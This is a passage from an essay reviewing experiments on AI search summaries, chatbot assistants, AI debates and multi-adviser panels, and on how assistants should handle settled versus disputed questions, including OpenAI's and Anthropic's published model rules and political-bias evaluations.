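People who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Reading the pages may have helped, but the people who opened nothing were also more likely to have seen a wrong summary. Among people with plain links, 85% opened a result, compared with 64% of those who had the wrong summary without the chatbot.

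The coaching chatbot did not clearly help. In its group, 52.2% of people answered correctly, nine points more than in the group that saw only the wrong summary, but that difference could be chance. Nearly everyone talked to the chatbot, for about three minutes on average, and only 42% then opened a result. One person complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results".

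Nobody in this experiment saw a correct summary, so its results alone can't give a break-even figure. If a correct summary had brought people to 75%, as the correct snippet did in 2022, the break-even would be 71%.

### How accurate AI summaries are

Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model.

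The links became less useful for checking answers over the same months. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Oumi found that only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported.

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google made. This is a decent reply to the complaint about errors, but it doesn't address what people search for. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in screening, such as which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Ordinary factual searches are probably easier.

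The test was lenient in other ways. Every question had one short answer, and Oumi scored only the fact the question asked for, so a summary with the right year and two false details would count as correct. Language models did the scoring, and people checked only a small sample.

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported, compared with Oumi's 33%. The difference is probably partly because Oumi compared the summaries with the particular passages Google linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. The 11% consists of claims that no cited page mentioned (7.0%), claims that a cited page contradicted (2.7%) and claims on which the cited pages disagreed (1.4%). Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from videos and social media posts. If those sources had supported every claim they could have, the unsupported share would have been about 5%.

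A summary can be supported by a source and still be wrong. In Oumi's test, a summary gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, but the right answer was 1986. Its sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search cites fewer highly credible sources than ordinary search does, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite. They think their measure is better because it scores each website instead of putting sites into broad classes. They also found almost no relationship between the quality of a summary's sources and how faithfully it reported them, so better sources alone would probably not fix the unsupported claims.

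### Why an average can mislead

The summaries are 91% accurate, well above all the break-even estimates. By the 70% calculation, about 72% of people would get the answer right with boxes that accurate, compared with 63% with plain results. But 91% is an average, and accuracy may differ on the questions people actually search for.

Suppose 80 of every 100 searches are easy, and a summary is right on 99% of the easy ones and 59% of the hard ones. Its average accuracy is 91%. On the 20 hard searches, its accuracy is well below 70%, so people would do better with plain results. On the easy ones it adds little, because most people would have found the answer anyway. A product could therefore average 91% and still help mostly on the searches where people need it least.

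Errors do seem to bunch together in Xu and colleagues' data. If each of a summary's 13 or so claims had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 22% of summaries would have no unsupported claims, and hardly any would have more than half their claims unsupported. But 42% had no unsupported claims, and 205 of the 7,491 summaries had more than half unsupported. Some of those 205 are probably weather forecasts, which were accurate when Google showed them but no longer matched the cited pages by the time the researchers saved those pages.

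The broad subject of a search is a poor guide to where the errors are. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 95%, but once the researchers set aside searches for live information such as weather and school closings, 18 of the 19 categories were between 86% and 95%. Difficulty probably depends more on the particular question than on its category. For example, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports that the summaries support some conspiracy theories but not all.

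The break-even is therefore most useful when applied to one question at a time. Google says it shows summaries only where it has "high confidence" in their quality. If that confidence is accurate, Google can leave out the summary on the 20 hard searches and keep it on the rest. None of these audits tested whether Google does this.

### Assistants compared with watching or reading

A person without an answer box has to find the information another way, and may not bother. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about short news and history videos, on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For some of this second group, the assistant answered correctly in the first two rounds and then,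 without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points compared with no assistant, and the deceiving assistant lowered it by 29 to 32 points, to about 20%. People who had watched that part gained 3 to 7 points from the helpful assistant and lost 5 to 9 from the deceiving one. Average confidence stayed close to 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

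The assistant adds less than the full gain of 27 to 35 points, because having it also led people to watch less of the video. People without an assistant watched the relevant part for 75% of the questions, while people with one went straight to the assistant for 42% and never watched that part. Many of those people would otherwise have found the answer in the video.

Counting everyone, whether or not they watched, gives a fairer comparison. For the longer videos, roughly three-quarters of answers were right without an assistant, nearly nine in ten with the helpful one, and fewer than half with the deceiving one. On those rough figures, the assistant has to be right a little over 70% of the time for people to get more answers right with it than without it, which is close to the estimate from the snippet experiment.

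A few people became suspicious. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video on about 16% of questions when the answers were wrong, up from about 8%. Most people had just seen two rounds of good answers and had no particular reason to start checking.

An assistant does better when it has a good source and sticks to it. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher asked 1,463 California voters questions about a measure on the state's November 2024 ballot, such as a higher minimum wage. While answering, half could consult the official voter guide, and the other half could use a chatbot that answered only from that guide.

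For basic questions, whose answers were on the first page or two, the chatbot made no difference to accuracy and people took about five seconds longer. For questions that required reading further, it raised the share of correct answers from 76% to 89% and saved about seven seconds. About 11% of the time, the chatbot replied that the information was not available. An assistant that guessed in those cases might have misled some people.

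People with the chatbot were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to the harder questions. But they also gave about half as many wrong answers, which may fully explain the difference. The experiment doesn't clearly show that the chatbot made them better at judging when to doubt an answer.

The advantage was gone a week later, when people answered similar questions without either source, so the chatbot apparently hadn't helped them remember the answers. This isn't very surprising, since about a third of the messages to the chatbot contained survey questions that people had pasted in.

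### Links raise trust whether or not they work

People rarely click the sources in an AI summary. *Answer Bubbles* cites a Pew Research finding that they did so in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and asked how accurate, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. Adding links made people trust the AI answers more, and the increase was the same when the links were broken or invented.

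People trusted the same text somewhat less when the researchers presented it as AI search than as ordinary search. This difference failed one of the paper's statistical checks, which the results for links passed. People who trusted the AI answers more also spent less time on them.

Li and Aral measured trust, not accuracy, so their experiment can't show how many people would believe something false. Still, links that reassure people without prompting them to check could make a wrong summary more harmful. Adding more links would not fix this. Google could do more by making sure its links support the answer, because people already act as if the links do.

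The researchers also coloured the text to show how certain the AI was. This lowered trust even when some of the text was green, for high certainty. People may have taken any sign of uncertainty as a reason to doubt the whole answer. To be useful, the colours would need to make people doubt the right parts, and the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

### When one answer helps and when it harms

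As with opinions, a single answer has the most influence on people who are unsure, and a wrong one harms them most. In the 2022 experiment, people who began with little confidence gave a wrong final answer 34% of the time after seeing plain results, 22% after a correct answer box and 80% after an incorrect one. For people who began confident, the figures were 39%, 29% and 44%. Based on these error rates, the box would have to be right about 79% of the time to help the unsure group, but only about 34% of the time to help the confident one. Each error rate comes from only 30 to 50 answers, so the size of the gap between the groups is very uncertain. People who are unsure are also more likely to be searching in the first place.

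A plain list can mislead people too. In the 2026 experiment, 89% of people correctly said that melatonin helps with jet lag, but only 42% were right about antioxidants and 33% about traction. The correct answer for both of those treatments is no, but result snippets that said only yes were about twice as common as those that said only no. People's first clicks made this worse, with 56% going to snippets that said only yes and 2% to snippets that said only no. A correct "No, traction doesn't help" at the top of the page might help more than ten more links, though this experiment didn't test such an answer.

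One answer is less useful to someone who is still working out what they want. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had people search a catalogue of several thousand live events. Replacing the browsable list with AI chat mainly hurt people who were exploring, not those looking for a particular artist, venue or team. Without a list, people had to guess what the catalogue contained. They asked for kinds of event it didn't have, searched too narrowly, and often took one of the first suggestions. The results were similar with three models of different ages, so a better model may not solve the problem.

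## Whether people judge better when shown several answers

Librarians who leave the judgment to readers expect them to judge well once they see the competing views. With an AI assistant, "several answers" could mean different things. The parent asking about melatonin might get the best argument that nightly use is safe for a six-year-old and the best argument that it isn't. The parent might instead get three replies from one model, or one each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

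Opposing arguments show what someone could say for each side, even if one side is wrong. Repeated replies show how consistent a model is. Replies from different models show whether separately built systems agree, although those systems learned from much of the same text.

### An argument on each side

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people judged whether claims drawn from Wikipedia were true. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from GPT-3.5 that gave a verdict, an argument on each side from the same model, or the passages plus the explanation. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

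| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| An argument on each side | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overreliance clearly fell when people saw both sides. They caught far more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. They did no better than people who only read the passages, though with 16 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

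People's comments suggest why. In about 42% of cases, they judged by which side sounded stronger. That works if the wrong side makes a visible mistake. For example, the argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that it has 14.

Showing people both sides doesn't help them judge if the wrong side is fluent and consistent. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument for the claim repeated that ranking, and the argument against it gave his rank as fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from the arguments alone which is right.

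In another 27% of cases, both arguments supported the same verdict because the model had failed to argue for the wrong side. People reasonably took this agreement as a sign that the verdict was right. Such agreement has probably become rarer, because newer models are better at arguing for whichever side they are assigned. When the model does argue both sides, giving them equal length can also make them seem equally well supported when they aren't.

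### Debates between AI advocates

Later experiments let the two sides answer each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19 for three rounds and cited references. The 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, could question both sides. Debates raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%, and sceptics gained about as much as everyone else. With a single AI adviser, the share went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

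However, the researchers told the adviser which side to argue, and it was the right side only about half the time. By the paper's counts, people's final answers were correct 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. People therefore did much better with a debate than with an adviser arguing for the wrong answer, but worse than with one arguing for the right answer.

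The debates did help people who were already right keep their answers. Participants with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. After each person read one debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single advocate, again right half the time, produced no gain.

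This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fewer than half of the debate group were right at the start, so the group would also have improved if people had dropped their first answers and guessed. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right at the end, and a group guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debates seem to have weakened wrong beliefs, but it is less clear that they led people to the right ones.

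Carro and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. Debates worked better than a single advocate when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge, a person or a weaker model, couldn't see. Without such an advantage, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. This fits the Joe Torre example, where readers were given a second opinion when they needed a fact.

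### Repeated answers from one model

In one experiment, 252 people in the United States and Britain each read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages said the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, and others said Germany.

When the passages disagreed, people thought the AI was less capable but scored better on questions about what they read. Some said the conflict made them stop and think. The benefit was clear with two passages but not three.

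When the AI's passages disagreed, people were less willing to follow it but not much better at telling when it was right. When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had first given a different answer switched to the AI's. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. They followed a correct majority 71% of the time and an incorrect one 69% of the time. These results come from one question with two plausible answers.

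Agreement can mislead people too. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people at a university each read one GPT-4 reply to a question, a set of ten replies to it, and another set of ten with the similarities highlighted. They found no significant differences in trust or workload, which isn't surprising with so few people. But in interviews, some participants treated agreement among the replies as evidence. One said the overlap made the model seem "pretty reliable".

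One of the paper's questions shows how a vote among a model's replies can choose the wrong answer. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten printed replies begin by naming Keira. A model that makes a mistake once is likely to repeat it, so Keira would have won the vote.

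A contradiction within a single reply can be a useful warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers to difficult trivia questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and some of those came with explanations that contradicted them. One of these answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

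When a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself, people answered correctly 30% of the time, and about 70% accepted the wrong answer even though its explanation disproved it. When the explanation was consistent, people answered correctly 17% of the time. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may be because those questions were easier.

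### Several advisers and the pull of a majority

Different models make different mistakes, so asking several should help more than asking one model several times. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with panels of one, three or five AI advisers. Participants in Japan predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. They then read each adviser's prediction and reasons before making a final choice.

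Three advisers did better than one on income, where average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and on dating, where the median rose from 64% to 68%. They made no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the tasks.

These gains are small. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, so someone who always copied one adviser would have scored 70%. On dating, the typical participant scored lower than that even with three advisers.

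If the advisers' mistakes had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But the advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, with GPT-4o writing up their reasons, so their mistakes weren't independent. The extra two advisers may have had little to add, which would partly explain why five didn't help. Commercial chatbots also share much of their training text, so their mistakes probably overlap too.

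A majority can strongly influence people's answers. On income, participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time, compared with 44% when one adviser dissented. When participants had been right and the panel wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a divided one. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

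Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because the advisers were usually right when they all agreed. But people can't easily tell whether agreement comes from separate evidence or from a shared mistake. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that AI advisers are easy to copy, so someone could create an artificial majority to steer people.

A single dissenter in a panel of five weakened the panel's influence on the reoffending and dating tasks, and people were still more accurate after reading the advice. But when the panel split three to two, the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. A parent who hears from three assistants that melatonin is fine and from two that it isn't may judge the question no more accurately than before.

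### Whether people look

Extra answers can't help people who don't read them. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to interpret three poems. Some had no help, some saw one AI interpretation, and others could see three, but had to click buttons to see the second and third. Poems are unusually well suited to showing several answers, because several readings can all be good.

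People with three AI interpretations of a poem available looked only at the visible one 42% of the time and at all three 46% of the time. On a five-point scale, graders scored their work 0.6 points higher than unaided work, while people given a single interpretation scored 0.9 points higher. The single interpretation also made people enjoy the poems more and feel more able to interpret them, but having three had neither effect. One participant called the AI "a threat that I had to do better than" and avoided the extra interpretations.

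The quality scores partly reflect borrowing, since people whose wording overlapped heavily with the AI's got scores closer to the AI's. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about whether people understood the poems better. But it does show that people can be offered three views without considering them.

Experiments on sources give very different figures for how often people look:

| Setting | What people had to do | How often they looked |
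|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary (Pew) | Leave the results page | 1% of visits |
| Trivia questions (Kim and colleagues) | Open a link | 26% of answers with links |
| Fact-checking (Warren and colleagues) | Open a box on the same screen | 64% of people opened every document |

The last row comes from *Show me the evidence*, in which Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents beside each verdict. All but three people opened at least one document. Warren and colleagues think this was partly because the evidence was so easy to reach.

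That is plausible, but the task mattered too. Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so they were paid to check. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People seem to check more when someone is watching or has asked them to, which is rarely the case when they search at home.

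Explanations also reduced checking. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of people opened every document when the AI gave only a verdict and a certainty score, but 55% to 57% did when it also gave an explanation. Overall, people accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

### Whether citations inform or persuade

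Kim and colleagues found that links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the AI gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and cut agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none.

But when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though about two-thirds of them still gave the wrong answer.

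In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 participants to research a disputed question with a chatbot, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Some participants saw no sources, and others saw them in one of four layouts. Participants hovered over sources about 25 times each when the list was always visible, but they averaged less than one click per person in every layout.

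There is thin evidence that one layout, a sidebar that lined up each source with the sentence citing it, made people agree more with the claim they were researching. If it did, sources that hardly anyone opened were changing opinions. But the researchers tested many combinations of layout and outcome, so one could reach significance by chance. In their model, the sidebar's effect also varies with the number of citations, and the headline figure appears to describe a sidebar with no citations. The model's estimates imply that the effect would disappear at around 30 citations.

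Li and Aral's finding that broken links raise trust as much as working ones seems to conflict with the finding that links help people spot wrong answers. The settings explain much of the difference. Li and Aral asked people how trustworthy an answer seemed, which they could judge at a glance. The trivia experiment asked for a correct answer and supplied working links to mostly accurate pages, so anyone who checked could benefit. A disputed question has no correct answer to score responses against, so more agreement doesn't show that the sources have informed anyone.

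### What another view costs

A second view has to correct more mistakes than it causes. In Si's experiment, giving an argument on each side instead of one explanation cost people 14 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained them 21 when it was wrong. The two come out even when the AI is right 60% of the time. The same calculation works for other experiments:

| Alternative to a single AI answer | The single answer does better if the AI is right more than |
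|---|---|
| An argument on each side (Si and colleagues) | 60% of the time |
| Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) | 70% of the time |
| A debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% of the time |
| Links without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 75% of the time |

These are rough figures from small groups and difficult questions, but they are close to the 70% or so at which an answer box matches a plain list of results. They also explain why showing several views works so well in experiments where the AI is wrong half the time. Suppose an assistant is right 91% of the time, as Oumi found for Google's summaries, and people react as they did in Si's experiment. They would judge correctly about 82% of the time with one explanation and 71% with an argument on each side.

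The calculation assumes that people stay equally alert as the AI improves. Someone who has seen fifty good answers in a row may check the next one less carefully and so miss more of the remaining mistakes.

Extra views also take time. People took 2.5 minutes per claim to read the passages, compared with 1 minute for the explanation, and overall accuracy was about the same. The COVID-19 sessions averaged about 11 minutes per claim. That may be reasonable for a decision about a child's medicine, but few people would spend that long checking a claim about Joe Torre.

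Showing several views is therefore most likely to help when the AI has a substantial chance of being wrong and the reader sees only two or three views, all on the same screen. The views also need to include something the reader can check. Two studies of melatonin in children that reported different results would help the parent judge better than two confident paragraphs would, provided the parent could understand the studies.

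Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when the AI is probably right and the original passages when it is probably wrong. This would avoid most of the downside, but only if the system can distinguish the two cases. Another option, which none of these experiments tested, is to give a verdict followed by the best evidence against it, so that people in a hurry have an answer and others have a reason to look further.

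## Which questions call for one answer and which for several

A sensible rule for an AI assistant is to give one answer when a question is settled and several views when it is disputed, but someone must first decide which questions are settled. The assistant usually does this without saying so.

### Three tests

An assistant could sort questions by whether experts agree, by whether people disagree about facts or about values, or by whether the public is divided. These tests don't always give the same result.

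Researchers who have studied whether vaccines cause autism agree that they don't. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism in those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The question is also factual, so the first two tests call for one answer. But when Gallup asked Americans in 2024, 13% said vaccines cause autism, 36% said they don't and 51% were unsure. Under the public opinion test, an assistant should therefore present several views, even though the evidence supports only one.

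The expert test has a weakness too, because someone must decide who the experts are, and even a national health agency may not be a safe choice. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. An assistant that deferred to the agency would have changed its answer that day, although no new study had shown a link.

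Economists disagree about the minimum wage. In 2013 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether a federal minimum of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed, and most of the others were uncertain. More research hasn't ended the argument. Arindrajit Dube's 2019 review for the British government found very small effects on employment, while David Neumark and Peter Shirley's review of American studies found that 79% estimated job losses.

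Values also matter, because people who accept the same estimate of lost jobs can still disagree about raising the minimum wage. Pew found in 2021 that 62% of Americans favoured a $15 minimum wage and 38% opposed it. It is unclear under the public test whether that split counts as divided.

School uniforms are a different case because experts have little evidence to judge by. England's Education Endowment Foundation, which reviews research for schools, rates the effect of uniforms on attainment as unclear for this reason. Most of the argument is about values such as equality and self-expression. Nearly all English secondary schools require a uniform and most American public schools don't, so the public test might give different results in the two countries.

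| Question | Do experts agree? | Facts or values? | Is the public divided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes, that they don't | Facts | Yes |
| Should the minimum wage rise? | No | Both | Somewhat |
| Should pupils wear uniforms? | Mainly that the evidence is thin | Mostly values | Depends on the country |

The facts-or-values test works best when applied to each part of a question separately. "Should the minimum wage rise?" includes a factual question, "Would employers cut jobs?", and a value question, "How many lost jobs would higher pay be worth?" An assistant can report the state of the evidence on the first, including where reviewers disagree, and leave the second to the person. The parts are sometimes hard to separate. "Is melatonin safe?" sounds factual, but a parent and a pediatrician could agree on every number and still differ over how much risk is acceptable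 for a child who can't sleep.

Public opinion can show where an answer needs more explanation, though it is a bad guide to which answer is right. If half of Americans are unsure whether vaccines cause autism, a bare "no" probably won't help them much. They also need to hear the evidence, such as the study of Danish children.

### What false balance does to readers

Newspapers faced this problem long before AI assistants did. Reporters often quote one person on each side, and readers may infer that experts are evenly divided. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural causes explain all of it.

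In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly gave 327 people an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, an article with only one side's claims, or an unrelated article. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided.

Reading a comment from each side can make it harder for people to judge how much experts agree, even when they are told how many experts are on each side. In experiments Derek Koehler published in 2016, everyone saw a full count of how a panel of experts had voted, and some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from questions on which they didn't. They were also less likely to think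 that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

If an assistant gives two views equally long paragraphs, adding that "97% of scientists agree" won't necessarily undo the effect. In 2015, Clarke, Dixon and two colleagues found some support for a better format, in which an article reports both sides but also tells readers which side most of the evidence supports. None of these experiments used AI answers, but readers can probably draw the same wrong inference from two paragraphs by a chatbot as from two quotations in a newspaper.

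An answer to a disputed question, such as whether schools should require uniforms, seems to need substantial space for each side, as the search experiments suggested. But the same layout misleads people about settled matters, such as established facts about vaccines. The assistant therefore has to decide whether a question is disputed or settled before it chooses a layout.

### Closing a question too early

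The opposite error is to treat an open question as settled. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children under three who were at high risk of allergies. British officials had given similar advice. An assistant using the expert test in 2003 would have presented this advice as settled.

The Academy withdrew the advice in 2008 because the evidence for it was weak. In 2015, a London trial of 640 high-risk infants showed that avoiding peanuts had raised the risk of allergy. By age five, 17.2% of the children who had avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3.2% of those who had eaten them regularly. US guidelines now recommend introducing peanuts to the babies at highest risk at four to six months.

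Some expert agreement has stronger evidence behind it than the peanut advice did. That advice was a precaution that nobody had tested in a trial, while the finding on vaccines and autism rests on studies of hundreds of thousands of children. So the expert test needs a second step, checking what the agreement rests on. An assistant in 2003 could still have given parents one answer, to wait until age three, while warning them that no trial had tested this advice and that it might change.

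Facebook made this mistake in February 2021, when it began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the possibility of a laboratory leak was getting serious attention. US intelligence agencies have since reached different conclusions about where the virus came from, often with low confidence. Facebook had good reasons to worry about false claims during a pandemic, but it treated the question as settled when its moderators had no way to answer it.

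### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and issued the current edition on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

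That could encourage the model to guess. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed comparison of the old and new editions, the new one is meant to prevent this. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with people who might regret a request on reflection. But according to the Spec, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" is undermining human agency.

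Anthropic's rule is much the same. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the company's assistant, Claude, should look for the most plausible reading of a request, interpret it "neither too literally nor too liberally", and ask for clarification when the ambiguity is genuine. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. A reference librarian would object to little in either document, but the models tested on ambiguous questions seldom asked for clarification.

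According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the new Spec lets the model take a side when a user or developer asks it to, but otherwise tells it to approach questions objectively. The model should not choose a viewpoint by guessing what the person asking would like to hear, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). So a user who sounds conservative should get the same answer about the minimum wage as one who sounds liberal.

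In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), the company used the facts-or-values test but treated a short list of values as settled. For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was to give laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception was fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, which the model was to state clearly are wrong.

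The edition's examples are more revealing than its rules. One example asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The model answer gives a paragraph for and a paragraph against, then says that the decision involves weighing revenue, economic effects and fairness. This is fair but incomplete, because it treats the whole question as one of values when only part of it is. Whether raising these taxes "could discourage investment" is a factual matter that economists have studied, and the answer gives the reader no idea how large the effect might be.

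Another example shows that a reply can be too balanced. When someone asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply begins "Absolutely!", while the reply marked as a violation goes on to add a caveat with "However". On affirmative action, one approved reply offers several perspectives and ends with "Why do you ask?", the kind of question that trainers tell librarians to avoid.

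The October 2025 edition also instructed the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict. For example, the belief that vaccines cause autism has some acceptance but no good evidence, and the rule does not specify how much attention it should get.

Anthropic's constitution comes closer to settling this. It asks Claude to offer balanced information where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and generally not to volunteer opinions on such questions. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. The constitution says that even-handedness doesn't excuse false balance. Claude must still judge which people are reasonable and informed.

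Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Rules for sorting questions are most useful in hard cases, like the peanut advice in 2003, because easy ones, like whether the Earth is flat, can be sorted without them.

Published rules also describe only how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements taken from such documents, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%, but the statements covered behaviour in general, so the result doesn't show how well the models follow the rules about balance.

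### Testing for even-handedness

Both companies have tested their models for political bias. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scored the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed any sign of it.

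*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested AI models with pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A model judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

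But Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28% of its replies. A model can still score well on the paired test by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each side, much as Foskett's ideal librarian would serve readers of opposite politics. Of the four meanings of neutrality, the test mainly measures serving all users alike. It is a much weaker measure of whether any one user sees more than one view.

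For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), independent researchers Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans about this. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

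This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 0.01%. The two studies used different questions, models and judges, and OpenAI's figure covers all ChatGPT traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. OpenAI also wrote its own definition of bias and supplied the judge, so its figure will miss any bias the definition leaves out. Perceived slant is an imperfect measure too, because people tend to think a chatbot is unbiased when it agrees with them. The best evidence in the study of perceived slant is the agreement between Democrats and Republicans, because shared partisanship can't explain it.

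All these tests reward equal treatment of both sides, but the right answer to a settled question favors one side. A model that treated both sides of the vaccine claim equally could pass a test of even-handedness and still mislead everyone who asked. A better test would mix settled and disputed questions, and take marks off for balance on the settled ones and for taking sides on the disputed ones.

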